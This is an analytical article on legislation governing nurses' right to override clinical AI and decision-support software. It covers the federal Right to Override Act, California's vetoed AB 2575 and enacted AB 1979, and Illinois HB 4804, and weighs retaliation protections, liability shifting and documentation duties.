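| Federal S. 2997, the Right to Override Act | Introduced October 9, 2025, and referred to committee; lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
| California AB 2575 | Vetoed September 30, 2026 |
| California AB 1979 | Signed September 30, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois HB 4804 | Introduced in the 2025–2026 session; lapses in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it first |

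### The federal Right to Override Act

The bill, by Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, covers almost anyone who employs health care professionals, including hospitals, health insurers and schools with a nurse's office. It defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. It also applies to older software that follows fixed rules from clinical guidelines, as well as to machine learning. An employer that uses such software would have to:

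- adopt a policy that lets a professional override an output promptly when she judges that this is right for the patient, or when the law requires it;
- tell staff that the software is in use and that they may override it;
- train them in how it works, where it may be biased or limited, and when and how to override it;
- set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union that represents the staff, to meet at least every three months;
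- review the committee's findings and other staff feedback, including reports of outputs that staff often have to override;
- prohibit the sharing of override data about identifiable professionals.

Protection under the policy depends on the professional's judgement "at the time of the override". A nurse in Beebe's position could therefore withhold fluids because of a patient's dialysis catheter and keep her protection even if the patient later proved able to tolerate them.

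The committee could have heard Beebe's objections to the BioButton before the device reached her unit. The hospital would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them.

The bill restricts the sharing of override data, meaning any record of who followed the software and who didn't. Without such limits, a hospital could rank its nurses by how often they follow the alerts. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a nurse educator could show a manager that one nurse keeps dismissing alerts that turn out to be right. The restriction also has exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal cases involving malpractice, negligence or a breach of any law. A nurse's override record could still appear in a lawsuit against her.

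The ban on retaliation covers firing, worse shifts, poor evaluations, lost training and unsuitable assignments. The US Senate bill would also protect a worker who complains about a possible violation or discusses one with a colleague. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeat. The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policies and training through the office that handles medical privacy complaints.

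The bill's effect is less clear for a nurse who refuses an AI-drafted order that a physician has signed. She could argue that she made a decision contrary to the software's output, but her employer could reply that it disciplined her for refusing a physician's order. Hart's case is simpler in one respect, because no physician had ordered the fluids when he refused them. Many AI-generated orders will arrive with a physician's signature, and the definition of an override doesn't mention signed orders.

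### California's vetoed bill, AB 2575

AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against nurses and other workers "based solely on" their overriding or relying on an AI output. Its author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI, and that workers then risk being blamed when its advice is wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, quotes that argument.

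The final text protected workers who relied on AI. To avoid encouraging them to stop checking, it preserved their duty to meet the standard of care and exercise independent judgement. An employer could not have punished a nurse just for following a sepsis alert, but it could have disciplined her for giving fluids without examining the patient.

The bill became much narrower between April and September.

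| | April 2026 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI, rule-based decision support and other technology used in care | AI systems only |
| Information for staff | A dozen items on each tool, at hiring, 90 days before a new tool and yearly | None required |
| Retaliation ban | "Based on" override or compliance | "Based solely on" override or reliance |

GovBuddy's summary still lists a duty to disclose information about AI tools, but the final text printed below it does not include one. The final text also covers only AI. The UCSF ordering system was not AI, so a nurse who refused to give the 38½ tablets ordered through it would probably not have been protected.

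The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) noted in its May review that "solely" had been added. That word would have made cases harder to win. If a hospital fired a nurse both for refusing an AI recommendation and for being late twice that month, the override would not be the only basis for the firing. An earlier draft, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026), also protected a worker's "request to override" the software. The final retaliation clause does not mention requests, though nurses often have to request an override because they can't change an order themselves.

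The bill was harder to apply to hospital protocols. It preserved workers' duty to follow their employer's written procedures, except those that required them to accept an AI output. If a protocol required two liters of fluid whenever an AI alert appeared, a nurse who refused could have invoked this exception. If the protocol instead listed clinical conditions for giving the fluid, and the alert only prompted the nurse to check them, the hospital would have had a stronger case for requiring her to follow it.

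Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom said he vetoed the bill because the Labor Commissioner would have to decide clinical questions beyond the office's expertise. The commissioner enforces employment law and hears workers' complaints. The legislature had anticipated this objection, and the final text let the commissioner consider an employer's claim that the nurse had provided poor care without having to decide whether it was true.

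That wording only partly answers the governor. To decide whether a hospital fired a nurse solely for an override, the commissioner would need some idea of whether the hospital's complaint about her care was genuine. A panel of clinicians could advise on that, but the final text did not provide for one. The Department of Labor would have a similar problem under the federal bill.

The Assembly passed the final version 51 to 16. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, so the bill was three votes short there. The session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

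### Who pays when a nurse fails to override

In lawsuits by injured patients, AB 2575 would also have stopped the developer of an AI system, or the hospital that deployed it, from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the system was a superseding cause of the harm. A superseding cause is a later event so independent and unexpected that the law no longer holds the earlier wrongdoer responsible.

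Suppose a vendor's software reads a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms and drafts a heparin dose 2.2 times too high. The hospital has switched the software on without testing it, and a nurse gives the dose without noticing the error. The patient bleeds, and a jury awards $1 million, assigning 50% of the fault to the vendor, 35% to the hospital and 15% to the nurse. If the vendor instead persuaded the court that the nurse's failure to catch the error was a superseding cause, the vendor would pay nothing, and the hospital and the nurse would divide the whole award.

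| | Vendor pays its share | Vendor escapes liability |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $500,000 | $0 |
| Hospital | $350,000 | $700,000 |
| Nurse | $150,000 | $300,000 |

These figures are invented and leave out the rules under which one defendant may have to cover another's share. An employer also normally pays for its nurse's negligence, so the hospital would usually pay both of the lower amounts. The example still shows that barring the defense would keep the vendor in the case but would not clear the nurse. AB 2575 expressly let defendants present evidence that other people were partly at fault.

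The bill would have filled a gap in existing law. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, California already bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the company can still try to put all the blame on the person who failed to stop the AI.

A vendor might not succeed in arguing that a nurse's failure to catch an error was a superseding cause. An event is less likely to count as superseding if the defendant could have foreseen it, and a vendor can foresee that nurses will miss some errors. In *Norton*, the Louisiana court ruled that the nurse's mistake did not excuse the cardiologist. The bill would therefore have given injured patients more certainty, but it might have changed few outcomes.

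The liability rule had an exception for malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, which would have left some nurses exposed. A physician who had chosen an AI tool could presumably still have argued that the nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom's veto message did not discuss the liability rule. Legislators could reintroduce it on its own without addressing his objection about the Labor Commissioner.

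### What California enacted instead

AB 1979 requires health facilities and medical offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars these facilities and offices from using AI to independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, by the law firm Reed Smith, gives the start date as January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 nurses cannot yet rely on the law.

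The law will apply to UC Davis, where Beebe and her hospital described different rules for overriding a sepsis alert. A reasonable step would be to make sure that nurses know the actual rule. It is less clear whether a hospital may still require a physician's approval before a nurse skips a blood test, because AB 1979 protects judgement within a professional's scope of practice, and people can disagree about whether that decision falls within a nurse's scope.

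The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association as the bill's sponsor. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced the new protection under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The text covers all licensed professionals, but a nurse who read only that heading could easily miss that the protection includes her.

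The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as neutral on AB 1979 after amendments, but the association opposed AB 2575. The difference suggests that hospitals accept a general duty to respect clinical judgement more readily than penalties for retaliation and limits on their defenses in court.

Newsom signed two other measures that may help nurses indirectly. SB 503 requires developers to give hospitals documents on an AI system's intended use, training data, limitations and known risks of bias. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome this because developers are generally unwilling to provide such information. Nurses will see the documents only if the hospital passes them on. The other law bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone. A hospital could not fire a nurse just because software had flagged her overrides, but a manager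 who reviewed the flag could still decide to fire her.

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed seven of the nine AI bills unions wanted and vetoed two meant to protect health workers. The president of the California Nurses Association called the day of the signings historic, while the state labor federation's president said there is still work to do on AI in health care.

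### Older protections and union contracts

Some existing laws protect refusals without mentioning AI. Texas, for example, forbids employers from punishing a nurse for refusing to do something that would break the state's nursing rules, if she gives that reason when she refuses. This protection suits signed orders better than the newer bills do, because it depends on whether the act would be wrong, regardless of whether software proposed it. It is less useful to a nurse who has only a reasonable doubt about the order.

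A union contract can give nurses a right that the law doesn't. Beebe and her colleagues used their contract to make UC Davis's leaders discuss the BioButton, but the device still reached the unit, and the discussion gave nurses no right to ignore an alert.

Union contracts also commonly require a good reason for discipline and let an independent arbitrator decide whether the employer had one. The arbitrator can hear other nurses explain why an override was sensible, which partly avoids the problem Newsom saw in asking the Labor Commissioner. But most American nurses have no union, and a contract binds only one employer.

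### Illinois and the duty to write down a reason

HB 4804, introduced by Representative Bob Morgan, would place more duties on the nurse herself. AI output would be "advisory only", and she would have to review whether it was valid and relevant to her patient before relying on it. She would have to document why she accepted or rejected any output. When she used AI in a patient's care, the record would also have to include the system's name, version and role.

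A nurse could refuse to use AI, or to delegate work to it, when patient safety required this, and her employer could not retaliate against her for refusing in good faith. The good-faith standard is helpful because it would protect a nurse who was honestly mistaken. However, the right covers refusing to use the tool, and a nurse who receives a signed order may not be using AI herself. As with the federal bill, it is unclear whether the right would let her refuse that order.

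The Illinois General Assembly bill would also make breaking the AI rules a ground for disciplining a nurse. Under the Nurse Practice Act, the state can suspend or revoke a license and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A nurse could therefore be disciplined for failing to record a reason, even if her decision was right and the patient was unharmed.

Nurses would have to record a great many reasons if regulators took the phrase "any output" literally. The second version of Epic's sepsis model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so a nurse with five patients would receive 240 scores in a 12-hour shift. If she took 30 seconds to record a reason for each one, she would spend two hours on it. Regulators would presumably require reasons only for alerts or recommendations that she acted on, but the text doesn't include that limit.

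Busy nurses have a strong incentive to accept an alert if, like Mitchell in Modesto, they must call a physician and write a report to dismiss it. The Illinois rule would at least require them to give a reason for either choice.

### Does a duty to review protect patients?

A nurse who must give a reason may look at the patient again first. A clear legal duty might also make her feel more responsible, especially if she would otherwise assume that the physician and pharmacist had checked the order.

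A legal duty would give nurses another reason to look for errors but would not make the errors easier to see, which was the difficulty for participants at Ohio State.

The record such a duty creates can also hurt the nurse. If she writes "consistent with assessment" beside a dose that later harms the patient, a lawyer can quote the entry to show that she approved it. If she writes nothing, she has broken the rule. The hospital and the vendor can point out that a licensed nurse reviewed every output. A one-click note is no better evidence of careful thought than a physician's signature, but it adds her name to the record of the decision.

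A blanket duty to review is therefore likely to shift blame more than it prevents harm. No trial has tested this directly, and a duty limited to a few dangerous drugs might work better because nurses would have time to take it seriously. The more promising parts of HB 4804 would require hospitals to train nurses in each system's known failures and give them access to the data and main factors behind a recommendation. Showing a nurse these facts, such as the weight on Dana's heparin order, gives her something to check, which a duty to review alone may not do.

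### Objections and replies

Opponents of AB 2575 included the state's main physicians' and hospitals' associations and its chamber of commerce. One practical objection to such laws is the cost of complying. The April version would have required a hospital to prepare and update a dozen disclosures for every tool, and the federal bill would require training and regular committee meetings. Supporters can reply that a hospital should have most of this information before it uses a tool on patients. This reply is good for a sepsis model but weaker for a minor feature that helps clinicians find guidelines.

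A law that slows every AI tool equally can also harm patients by delaying the useful ones. Boussina and colleagues estimated that the San Diego alert prevented 22 deaths in five months. At that rate, waiting 90 days for a notice period to end would result in about 13 more deaths. The estimate is uncertain, and the real delay might be much shorter because a hospital could give notice while installing and testing the software.

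Physicians and hospitals also have reason to worry that nurses would ignore a sound protocol. The San Diego study linked wrongly dismissing an alert to a longer wait for antibiotics, though it couldn't show that the dismissal caused the delay. AB 2575 addressed this concern by preserving the standard of care and the powers of licensing boards and courts. The federal bill's override provision is looser because it depends on whether the professional judges the override appropriate and does not require that judgement to be reasonable.

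National Nurses United (2026) defended AB 2575 as a way to stop companies from scapegoating health workers for their software. In the union's announcement, the labor federation's president also said the bill would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". A rule that protects jobs, which is a legitimate aim for a union, may not make patients safer, so the arguments about jobs and safety need separate evidence.

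### Whether a right on paper changes what nurses do

The text of these laws and bills shows what a nurse could claim after a dispute, but not whether she would act differently during a shift. A new right will have little effect on nurses who haven't heard of it, and most clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey didn't know of any published policy on generative AI at work.

Even nurses who know the law may not trust it to protect them. A nurse can file a retaliation complaint only after her employer has acted against her, and she may wait months for a decision while she looks for another job. If she stays, she may have to keep working with the physician or charge nurse she refused to obey. The law can forbid a manager from giving her worse shifts, but her colleagues may still be unfriendly in ways it can't prevent.

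Protection from punishment helps only nurses who have noticed something wrong, as Hart and Beebe had. Participants in the experiments had nothing to fear from rejecting wrong advice but followed it anyway, so a ban on retaliation would not have helped them.

From January 2027, AB 1979 will let researchers measure the effect of a legal duty. They could compare how nurses in California and in other states respond to the same sepsis alert before and after that date. A rise in overrides alone would not show that the law had worked, because nurses might be dismissing more correct alerts as well as more false ones. Reviewers who don't know how the patients fared would also have to judge whether a sample of the overrides was right.
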